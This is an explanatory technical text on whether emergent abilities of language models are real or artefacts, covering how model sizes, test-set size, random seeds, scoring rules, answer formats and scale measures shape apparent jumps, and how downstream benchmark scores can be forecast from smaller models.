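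The choice of model sizes can change how abrupt a gain looks, even when the relation between scale and accuracy stays the same. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition illustrate this. Suppose the models' accuracy followed the S-shaped curve described earlier, which passes through 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The five largest models would then score about 0.3%, 0.9%, 3%, 8% and 80%, which gives a breakthroughness of 21. If OpenAI had trained three more models between the last two, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of compute, they would have scored about 18%, 37% and 61% on the same curve. Including them reduces breakthroughness to about 8, and the chart shows a fairly even climb. Adding GPT-3's three smallest models to the original five instead raises breakthroughness to nearly 150, because several tiny steps near zero lower the median.

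The published scores fit that gradual curve, but they would fit a sudden jump at 100 billion parameters just as well. An analyst who says that performance on three-digit addition improves sharply is assuming the curve's shape across a range of sizes where no model exists.

PaLM has only three sizes, of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which is too few for the numerical method to distinguish breakthroughness from linearity. Three models give two steps, and the median of two numbers equals their mean, so the two measures are identical. Breakthroughness then wrongly ranks a steady rise above a sudden jump. Scores of 20%, 20% and 60% give 1.4, while scores of 20%, 40% and 60% give 2.

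### Small test sets and lucky runs

A flat stretch at the bottom of a curve may also be partly due to having too few test problems. A model that can solve one problem in 200 will score exactly zero on a 100-problem test about 60% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra test problems for two arithmetic tasks on which the accuracy of GPT-3 models had seemed to jump. With the larger test sets, every model they could query scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy improved smoothly with model size.

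Chance can create jumps as well as hide them. A model that guesses at random on 32 five-option questions will score 37.5% or more about once in 60 attempts. If all 210 BIG-Bench tasks were that small and the largest model in a family had learned none of them, three or four of its curves would still end in a rise of that size. Most of the tasks are larger, which makes such flukes rarer, but analysts also have many more curves to choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. Multiplying those figures gives some 88,000 possible curves, though the paper puts the total at around a million. Anyone who searches that many curves for striking shapes without correcting for the number searched can expect to find some that arose by chance.

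A model's benchmark score also depends on chance in training, which a larger test set cannot remove. A number called the seed determines the network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Developers usually train one model at each size, so each point on a scaling curve reflects only one seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to count and to add, using 200 or more seeds at each size, and tested them on longer sequences than any in training. With the data and all other settings unchanged, the score stayed low and then jumped as the networks grew for some seeds, but rose almost in proportion to size for others. Runs tended to either succeed or fail, with few results in between, so a curve with one run per size showed a jump wherever a run failed at one size and succeeded at the next. On the addition task, the share of successful runs grew gradually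 with size.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models, using MMLU and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training such models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they reset the last layers to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When the questions made up a tenth of the mixture, copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the chance level. Copies of the model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better.

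Resetting the top of a finished model is a rough substitute for training a new one, so these results don't establish how much chance affected the published curves of GPT-3 or PaLM. But they do make it risky to draw strong conclusions from one point far above its neighbour. Pretraining loss, by contrast, varied little and evenly across the 80 copies, which is consistent with loss being easier to forecast.

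### Setting the rule before the test

Another weakness of hand classification is that the person deciding which curves are smooth and which are emergent has already seen them. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by choosing a rule before testing. They studied CodeGen, a family of programming models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating code and writing descriptions of code changes. For each task, they fitted a straight line to the four scores against the number of parameters and measured the average distance of the scores from the line. They would call the ability emergent if that average exceeded 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had chosen this limit by generating artificial smooth and emergent curves and finding a value that roughly separated them. The average distance did not exceed the limit on any of the three tasks.

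Fixing the limit in advance protects against moving it later to suit the results, but the limit may still be a poor one. Suppose the four CodeGen models had scored 0%, 0%, 0% and 80%. The best straight line misses those scores by an average of 0.096, so even this leap would have counted as non-emergent. The largest model lies so far to the right of the others that the line rises to pass near its score, despite the three zeros. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about whether the CodeGen models' abilities jump. O'Brien and colleagues note that their method can classify only the sizes they tested, and that including other sizes from the same family might change the answer.

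### From a smooth curve to a forecast

A smooth curve based on many closely spaced models and a large test set still makes it unlikely that the ability was absent below some size and present above it, at least within the range the models cover. Such a curve is also a reason to attempt a forecast. Ye and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a small neural network to predict missing entries in a collection of more than 56,000 BIG-Bench results. The BIG-Bench researchers had marked two of the five tasks it predicted best as highly linear.

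But a score can rise gradually and still fall well short of a forecast, and breakthroughness does not measure that shortfall. If four models score 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, a fifth at 60% gives a breakthroughness of 4. A fifth at 52% gives a lower value, 3.2, even though it is 8 points below the line through the first four. The trend can also change direction. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) mentions tasks on which performance first gets worse with scale and then recovers, and describes the diversity of scaling behaviour as a major obstacle to extrapolation.

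The results from Ye and colleagues show how much describing known scores can differ from forecasting new ones. Their network predicted a score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. When they hid a random tenth of the records, the network explained over 95% of the variation in the hidden scores. It did almost as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent (94%) as on the rest (95%). One of its five best-predicted tasks was modified arithmetic, a standard case of emergence.

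This may not contradict the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, because the network had information that a forecaster would lack. Records were hidden at random, so the network often had the same model's result on the same task with a different number of solved examples. Ye and colleagues suspect that it learned about the jump in modified arithmetic from such records.

Ye and colleagues then hid every result of the largest GPT-3 model, and the share of variation explained fell to 70%. For the largest PaLM model it fell to 15%, with a typical error of 27 percentage points, although the network still had the scores of the smaller PaLM models and of five other families. Another method might have extrapolated better. When they used a tenth of the hidden results to choose between versions of the network, but not to train it, the share explained rose to 82% for GPT-3 and 57% for PaLM.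 Seeing even a small share of the target model's scores can therefore make a gain seem much more predictable than it was.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that scaling curves with leaps, reversals or no trend are common, and that a predictable curve in one experimental setup does not guarantee one in another. A smooth CommonsenseQA curve from one family of models, tested in one question format, may therefore not carry over to another family or format.

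## Choosing the score and the answer format

Two researchers can score the same models' answers differently and disagree about whether an ability emerged. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the models in published scaling curves improve steadily, and that the curves jump because the score gives no credit until an answer is completely right.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose the correct answer to a sum is five tokens long, one for each digit, and an output counts as correct only if all five match. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss on a single token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

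$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives the correct token, so $p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that it gets all $L$ tokens right is

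$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L} = \exp\!\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

They compare this with token edit distance, a score that gives partial credit. It is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. Under the same assumptions it averages about $L(1-p)$. For an answer of five tokens, the two scores come out as follows:

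| Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance that all five are correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.22 | 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Going from 0.2 to 0.5 removes an average of 1.5 errors per answer, and so does going from 0.5 to 0.8. But the first raises accuracy by 3 points and the second by 30. On a chart of accuracy, the first would look flat and the second would look like the start of a jump.

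However, a forecaster who knew the small models' accuracies exactly could still predict the target model's accuracy. They would take the fifth root of each small model's accuracy to recover $p$, extrapolate $p$ to the target model, and raise the result to the fifth power. This fails when a small test set records a low accuracy as zero, because the fifth root of zero is zero. So the explanation depends on a small test set as well as a strict score, and Schaeffer and colleagues add a third factor, having too few large models to show the shape of the rise.

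They acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. In a sum, for example, one missed carry can spoil several digits. A rough calculation with GPT-3's three-digit sums suggests how much the strict score might explain. If every answer had three digits and each digit were one token, accuracies of 8% and 80% would correspond to a 43% and a 93% chance of getting a single digit right. The strict score would then exaggerate the improvement, showing a tenfold gain where per-digit accuracy slightly more than doubled, but that is still a large rise.

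### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query in March 2023, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger, while token edit distance, calculated from the same outputs, improved steadily. Roughly as the formulas predict, each extra digit in the answer reduced accuracy by a similar factor and increased edit distance by a similar amount. On the enlarged test sets described earlier, the small models' accuracy was low but not zero.

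For other model families, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. BIG-Bench uses 39 preferred scores, and the emergence score flagged possible jumps under at most five of them. Over 92% of the cases hand-labelled as emergent used one of two all-or-nothing scores. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Exact string match is 1 if the output matches the correct answer character for character and 0 otherwise. We would expect this pattern if all-or-nothing scoring produces the apparent jumps, but it would be weaker evidence if the same two scores were about as common among the tasks that nobody labelled emergent.

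A more direct test used LaMDA, because BIG-Bench includes its outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's accuracy had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For each question, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better.

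They also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that the choice of score can create a jump, but not that it caused any particular published jump. An early version of the paper went further and called the choice of score "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The version published at the NeurIPS conference says "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", and stresses that language models may still have emergent abilities.

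### Jumps that remain under other scores

Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in 2022 and judged it incomplete at best. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks on which models write out an answer, using scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. The jump appeared under every score. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of these scores can themselves produce sharp jumps. BLEU counts runs of up to four consecutive words that the output shares with a reference answer, and can fall to zero if they share no run of four. In simulations, BLEU and a version of ROUGE dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. Schaeffer and colleagues do not analyse BLEURT in this way, so their reply does not account for the jump under that score.

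The loss analysis of LaMDA by Wei and colleagues, described earlier, can support either side. The strict scores did hide progress, but that progress did not indicate when accuracy would rise. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the scale where the error rate began to fall. Extending the curve from the smaller models would not have predicted this bend, even though loss is a continuous score.

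The most direct challenge came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were two exam benchmarks, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues rescored the exam benchmarks with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score. Both continuous scores started to show real improvement at about the same loss as accuracy did.

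The Brier score had also fallen before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. The same could happen on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. A model that always puts all its probability on the first option is right a fifth of the time, and its Brier score averages 1.6. A model that gives every option 20% scores 0.8, half as much, though neither model has learned anything that connects questions to answers. Only a Brier score below 0.8 would show that a model can do better than guess.

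Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. They say that if Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance on the four tasks, and the smooth curves for the smaller models show no ability. Du and colleagues guessed that the scores had been divided because one published value seemed too low otherwise, so their reading of LaMDA is less certain than the results from their own models.

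They redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition does not require a sharp rise, and in their experiments the scores climbed gradually once they rose above chance. A forecaster with models on both sides of the threshold might extrapolate quite well, but one whose models all had losses above 2.2 would have had no trend to extrapolate, even with a continuous score. CommonsenseQA has also remained emergent under a continuous score in some tests. The 2025 paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* presents the explanations based on scores and on loss thresholds, and discusses another in which the apparent abilities come from a model's skill at learning from examples in its prompt.

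### When no smooth score is known in advance

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that many jumps in performance disappear under another score but denies that this makes emergence a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's chance of clearing it rises quickly from almost zero to almost one, but the height of the jump increases gradually with training, so someone who measures the height can predict the success.

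With a hurdle, height is the obvious thing to measure. Barak points out that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a model to get a series of steps right, and that nobody may know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. In an example from his own research, a network learned parity, which is whether an even or odd number of certain input digits are 1. Its error and loss both dropped abruptly during training. The weights on the relevant digits changed more gradually, but a researcher has to know which digits matter to look at those weights.

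If researchers find a smooth score only after the large model has succeeded, the score explains the jump in hindsight but doesn't show that they could have predicted it.

The choice of score also depends on what people want to know. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that replacing a score such as exact match with a smooth one gives little insight into the original score, which is the one evaluators care about. Someone using a model to add up invoices needs the correct total, and four correct digits out of five are not much help. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score depends on human preferences.

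A forecast of token edit distance therefore shows only that edit distance was predictable. To conclude that exact addition was not emergent, a researcher also needs a reliable way to convert the smooth score into accuracy. The formula $p^L$ does this at least approximately for sums. Multiple-choice questions need a different conversion, which depends on how the researcher puts the question to the model.

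### The ranked and lettered formats

A researcher can use either of two formats to ask a language model the CommonsenseQA question about the river and the falling water (the answer is "bridge").

In the ranked format, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The researcher appends each option in turn and records the probability the model assigns to it as a continuation. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and the model scores a point if that option is "bridge".

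In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A. waterfall, B. bridge, C. valley, D. stream and E. bottom, and asks for an answer. The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the five letters, and the model scores a point if B is the most probable.

The lettered format also requires the model to connect the answer to its letter. A small model might rate "bridge" as the most natural continuation but favour the letter A whenever it is given a list of options. It would get this question right in the ranked format and wrong in the lettered one. Over the whole benchmark, its lettered accuracy would be about 20%, however much it had learned about rivers and bridges. If larger models in the same family learn to use the letters, their lettered scores will rise suddenly above chance, while the ranked scores may have been rising all along. The lettered curve would then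 seem to show everyday knowledge emerging, although the new ability is answering by letter.

A continuous score would not remove this jump. The small model assigns the correct letter about a fifth of its probability on average, so that score is flat too. But the format does not explain every threshold. Du and colleagues note that RACE, a reading test, has prompts similar to MMLU's, yet scores on it improved from the start. They suspect the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies a passage containing the answer and MMLU requires specialist knowledge.

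In the ranked format, long answers tend to be less probable than short ones because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another probability. Researchers often correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the length of the answer. Suppose a model gives "bridge" a probability of 4% and "waterfall" 3%. Without the correction, it chooses "bridge". The negative logarithms are 3.22 and 3.51, and dividing them by six and nine letters gives 0.54 for "bridge" and 0.39 for "waterfall". The lower value wins, so the corrected choice is "waterfall". The correction can therefore change whether the model's answer is marked right or wrong, even though its probabilities are the same.

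The task loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes (ordinary English letters are one byte each). In this example, the task loss for "bridge" is 0.54.

### The wrong options

Task loss ignores the wrong options, which helps to make it smooth but also makes it hard to convert into accuracy. In the following invented example, one small model and two possible larger models answer the river question in the ranked format, without a correction for length:

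| | Small model | Larger model, first case | Larger model, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bridge" (correct) | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Probability of "waterfall" | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Probability of each other option | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Task loss | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Share of the five options' total for "bridge" | 20% | 40% | 27% |
| Result | wrong | right | wrong |

A forecaster who predicted the larger model's task loss perfectly would still not know whether the model answers correctly. In the second case, the larger model gives both "bridge" and "waterfall" a higher probability than the smaller model does, which is reasonable in a sentence about rivers, but the wrong answer is still more probable than the correct one.

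In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They tested five model families on a dozen widely used multiple-choice benchmarks, not including CommonsenseQA. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and score across the models in a family, where 1 means that more compute always went with a better score. They repeated this at each stage of converting probabilities into accuracy.

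On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Dividing that answer's probability by the total for all the options, as in the fifth row of the table above, reduced the share to 40%. Scoring the result only as right or wrong reduced it further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. The Brier score, which is calculated from the divided probabilities, did little better than they did because it also depends on the wrong options. A continuous score is therefore not enough to make multiple-choice performance predictable, which qualifies the advice many readers took from the 2023 paper.

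Schaeffer and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper why these fluctuations need not cancel out, even over a thousand questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either option was close to overtaking the correct answer, so there is no reason for gains on some questions to balance losses on others. They suggest forecasting the probability of every option on every question separately. This might work because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but at any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They leave open whether such forecasts would work.

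These results concern individual questions, and a benchmark average can still be much steadier. A forecaster can also learn the relation between average task loss and accuracy from the small models and hope it holds for larger ones. But the forecaster has to estimate that relation, whereas the formula $p^L$ for an arithmetic sum follows from the definition of the score if the tokens are independent.

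### How small a gain the test can detect

A test's resolution, the smallest difference in score it can show, is 0.08 percentage points on CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions, but chance blurs the scores much more. If a model's true accuracy is $q$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1221}} \approx 0.011$$

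or about 1.1 points at the chance level. A small model with a true accuracy of 21% has started to learn something, but its score will often be indistinguishable from a guesser's. Separating 21% from 20% by two standard errors takes 6,400 questions. A forecaster whose small models all lie between 20% and 22% is mostly fitting a curve to noise. Task loss uses each question better, since a rise from 2% to 4% in the probability of "bridge" registers even when the model still chooses "waterfall".

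On tasks where models write out an answer, blind guessing almost never succeeds, so a researcher can detect much smaller abilities by asking repeatedly. Language models usually choose each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. PassUntil, a method from Hu and colleagues, samples answers to each problem until $r$ of them are correct, then divides $r$ by the number of tries $K$. With $r = 1$, if the first correct program appears on the 8,000th attempt, the estimated pass rate is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%. An ordinary test with one attempt per problem would almost certainly have given a score of zero.

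They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and made at most 100,000 attempts. These settings give rough estimates. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and sampling stops at the first success, that success has a one in ten chance of coming within about 1,050 attempts and a one in ten chance of taking more than 23,000. Averaging over many problems does not fix this, because early lucky successes raise the mean estimate to about nine times the true rate. Waiting for a second success lowers it to about twice the true rate.

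Hu and colleagues nevertheless got useful forecasts from the method. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and found pass rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that would have scored zero on a conventional test. The rates rose steadily with size. To extrapolate them, they used

$$\text{Pass rate}(N) = \exp\!\left(-c\,N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is now positive. This has the same form as the accuracy formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, with the length of the answer absorbed into $c$. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line. On a set of programming problems, a line through the smaller models predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter model's result with a deviation of 0.05%. Here the forecast was of the strict score itself, so it needed no conversion. On some other tasks performance rose smoothly but faster than the formula allows.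 Better measurement revealed those gains early without making this particular formula fit them.

PassUntil does not suit CommonsenseQA because random guessing passes a five-option question one time in five. Hu and colleagues say the method does not suit multiple-choice tests in general. Repeated sampling would also add little, because the researcher can read the probability of each option directly from the model, and the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 1,221 questions.

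### Settling the score before the test

A researcher who computes five scores and reports the one with the smoothest curve can make almost any gain look predictable, and reporting the sharpest curve can make it look emergent. Deciding on the following points before running the target model prevents this:

- Name the score that the claim is about. If the claim is that a model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was predictable, the forecast has to end in an accuracy, even if it passes through task loss on the way.
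- Work out what a guesser would get on every score. On five options that is 20% for accuracy and 0.8 for a Brier score with equal probabilities. Improvement that stops short of the guesser's value is not evidence of the ability.
- Use one format and one correction for length for all the models. If the small models cannot handle letters, the ranked format is the better choice for the whole family, and a separate lettered test can show when the larger models learn to use them.
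- Record the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, so that a missed forecast can be traced to the task loss or to its conversion into accuracy.
- Compare the expected differences between the small models with the standard error, and find more questions if the differences are smaller.

Schaeffer and colleagues gave similar advice in 2023. They thought that continuous scores were probably better for forecasting and that anyone who prefers a strict score may need a lot of test data.

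Later work has mostly kept using the model's probabilities but changed which ones it uses. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, report that in DataDecide, a 2025 comparison of 25 collections of training text, scores based on the likelihood of answers could predict from very small models which collections would produce the best model with a billion parameters. The small models needed only 0.01% of the larger model's compute. However, picking the best collection is easier than forecasting a score, because it only requires ranking the collections correctly.

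Patel and colleagues recommend a different approach for hard reasoning tasks, on which small models all score about the same. They give the model an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps when given the solution up to that point. From these predictions they calculate 80 scores, including how often the expert's token is among the model's top choices and how uncertain the model is at each token, weighting some tokens more than others.

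They tested this on 18 models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They fitted a combination of the 80 scores on some benchmarks and checked it on others. Its ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true order, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. No single score was best on every benchmark. In a separate experiment, they used early checkpoints of a training run to predict accuracy after 18 times as much compute, and predictions from their scores had roughly half the error of the alternatives.

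That method is meant for benchmarks where the usual scores provide too little information for forecasting. Patel and colleagues accept that simpler measures, such as the likelihood of the correct answer, work well when a task has a fixed set of answers or when the models already score above chance. CommonsenseQA has a fixed set of answers, and small models can often beat chance in the ranked format, so predicting task loss and then converting it to accuracy is a reasonable choice.

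## Choosing the models and the measure of scale

After choosing the score and the answer format, a forecaster has to decide which models to put on the same curve and which measure of scale to plot on the horizontal axis. A bad choice can create a jump by itself. Suppose one developer's models score 25% with 10²⁰ FLOPs of training compute and 30% with 10²¹. Another developer's models, trained on better text, score 45% with 10²² FLOPs and 50% with 10²³. Within each family, the score rises by five points for every tenfold increase in compute, but a curve that combines the two families rises by 15 points between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs.

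### Thresholds differ between model families

Wei and colleagues note that PaLM scored above chance at 62 billion parameters on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where two larger models from other families, LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), scored near chance. Someone who had seen only the GPT-3 and LaMDA results might have concluded that these tasks need more than 175 billion parameters.

Training compute does not explain the difference, because it was almost the same for both models, at about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOPs for this PaLM model and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, PaLM's total corresponds to roughly 780 billion training tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. The Chinchilla formula, with its 2022 values, predicts a loss 0.26 above the minimum for PaLM and 0.28 above it for GPT-3, so PaLM's predicted advantage is small.

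That formula also doesn't account for differences in the quality of training text. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have benefited from better text, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from a design that splits numbers into digits. They knew of no study that had tested every difference, because the training runs would cost too much.

Thresholds can also fall as training methods improve. Researchers first found that further training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Others soon produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that raters preferred to much larger ones.

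A claim that an ability appears at 100 billion parameters applies to one family of models. The cleanest forecast uses smaller models from the target model's own family. They should share the same training text, design, training procedure and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so that the models differ only in scale.

### Parameters, compute and tokens

Parameter counts are easy to find, but they don't reflect how much text a model was trained on. Gopher and Chinchilla used similar compute, yet Wei and colleagues put the MMLU threshold at 280 billion parameters for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. This matters less in a family like GPT-3, where every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so compute rises roughly in proportion to parameters and the curve has a similar shape on either axis.

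Parameter counts are also misleading for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Such a model has more parameters than an ordinary one with the same training compute, so it appears too far to the right on a plot of performance against parameter count.

The parameter count of a very small model depends heavily on whether the researcher includes the table of numbers that represent each token. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and represents each one with 256 numbers, the table has 12.8 million parameters. Four layers of the usual design add only about 3 million more. The same model can therefore have about 3 million or 16 million parameters.

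Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to increase parameters much faster than training text, while Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since traced this well-known disagreement to how parameters were counted and to details of training that affect small models most. But when Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters on thoroughly tuned models, each gave a reasonable scaling law for pretraining loss.

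Training compute covers both parameters and text, but it combines them into one number, so two models with the same compute can have different losses. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and so does training one with 100 million parameters on 200 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.53 for the larger model and 2.73 for the smaller one. The larger model would have reached 2.73 after about 6 billion tokens, with less than a third of the compute.

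If the developer trained the small models for unusually long and the target model for a more typical length, the small models will look weak for their compute, and the target model may beat the trend for that reason alone. Compute works best as the measure of scale when every model in the family was trained on about the same number of tokens per parameter.

A forecaster can use parameter count and training tokens as two separate inputs, as the Chinchilla formula does. The small models then need to vary in their ratio of tokens to parameters. If each has exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the fit can hardly separate the effect of a larger network from the effect of more text. Even with well-chosen models, the two counts don't measure the quality of the text.

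### Pretraining loss as the measure of scale

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether it improved through more parameters, more tokens or a better design. Wei and colleagues plotted the MMLU scores of Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on a set of Wikipedia articles. The plot looked much like the one against compute, but they warned that differences in training data complicate such comparisons between model families.

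Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured how much those differences matter. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some came from transformers, the standard design for language models, and others from Mamba, which works quite differently. For each checkpoint they recorded the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, one of them CommonsenseQA. Within one training setup, the two losses followed

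$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

Here $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{task}}$ are the lowest losses that models could reach after training on that text, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants.

The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time, trained new models and measured the area between the old and new curves. Changing the training text gave an area of 0.22. Changing the tokenizer, architecture, model size, optimiser settings or context length gave only 0.01 or 0.02.

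They compared the six models below directly. Each has about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer. The last column gives the average over five benchmarks.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
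| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but their losses on the correct answers differ by 0.74. Mamba and Llama models trained on the same text differ by at most 0.16 in their losses on the correct answers. A forecaster who fitted one curve to all six models would also expect those trained on The Pile to do best on the benchmarks, but they do much worse than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

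Models trained on the same text to the same pretraining loss should have closely matching abilities. A forecaster can therefore plot benchmark scores against loss, put models of different sizes, designs and training lengths on one curve, and add checkpoints from each run to get many more points. A benchmark gain that looks irregular when plotted against parameter count may be regular when plotted against loss.

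The target model's loss is usually unknown until someone trains the model. A forecaster therefore has to predict the loss from the small models first, and any error in that prediction carries over to the predicted benchmark score.

Comparing losses between families also requires accounting for token length, which affects the loss per token. A loss of 2.80 per token with an average of 4 bytes per token is equivalent to a loss of 3.15 with 4.5 bytes, since both are 0.70 per byte. The loss threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found therefore applies to their training text and tokenizer, and another developer should not expect the same number.

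Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, their Mamba models' loss fit the formula well even though their accuracy never beat chance. Lourie and colleagues provide some evidence about accuracy. They trained two transformer designs on the same text. When they plotted accuracy against pretraining loss for several benchmarks that small models can partly solve, both designs followed a common trend.

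Some published models departed from the curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had fitted to their own models, possibly because those published models used the same embedding table to read and predict tokens. Nobody had yet tested that explanation.

### Tuning the small models

Before training, a developer chooses hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step. Bad choices leave a model with a higher loss than it could have reached with the same size and data. To study how this affects scaling laws, Lourie and colleagues fitted laws for pretraining loss to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions at 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit.

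The result depended strongly on the number of hyperparameter combinations tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, no usable law appeared. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need this much tuning because few combinations of settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and 73% with the larger one. Trying 16 raises the chances to 73% and over 99%. With little tuning, small models will often be worse than they could be, and by varying amounts.

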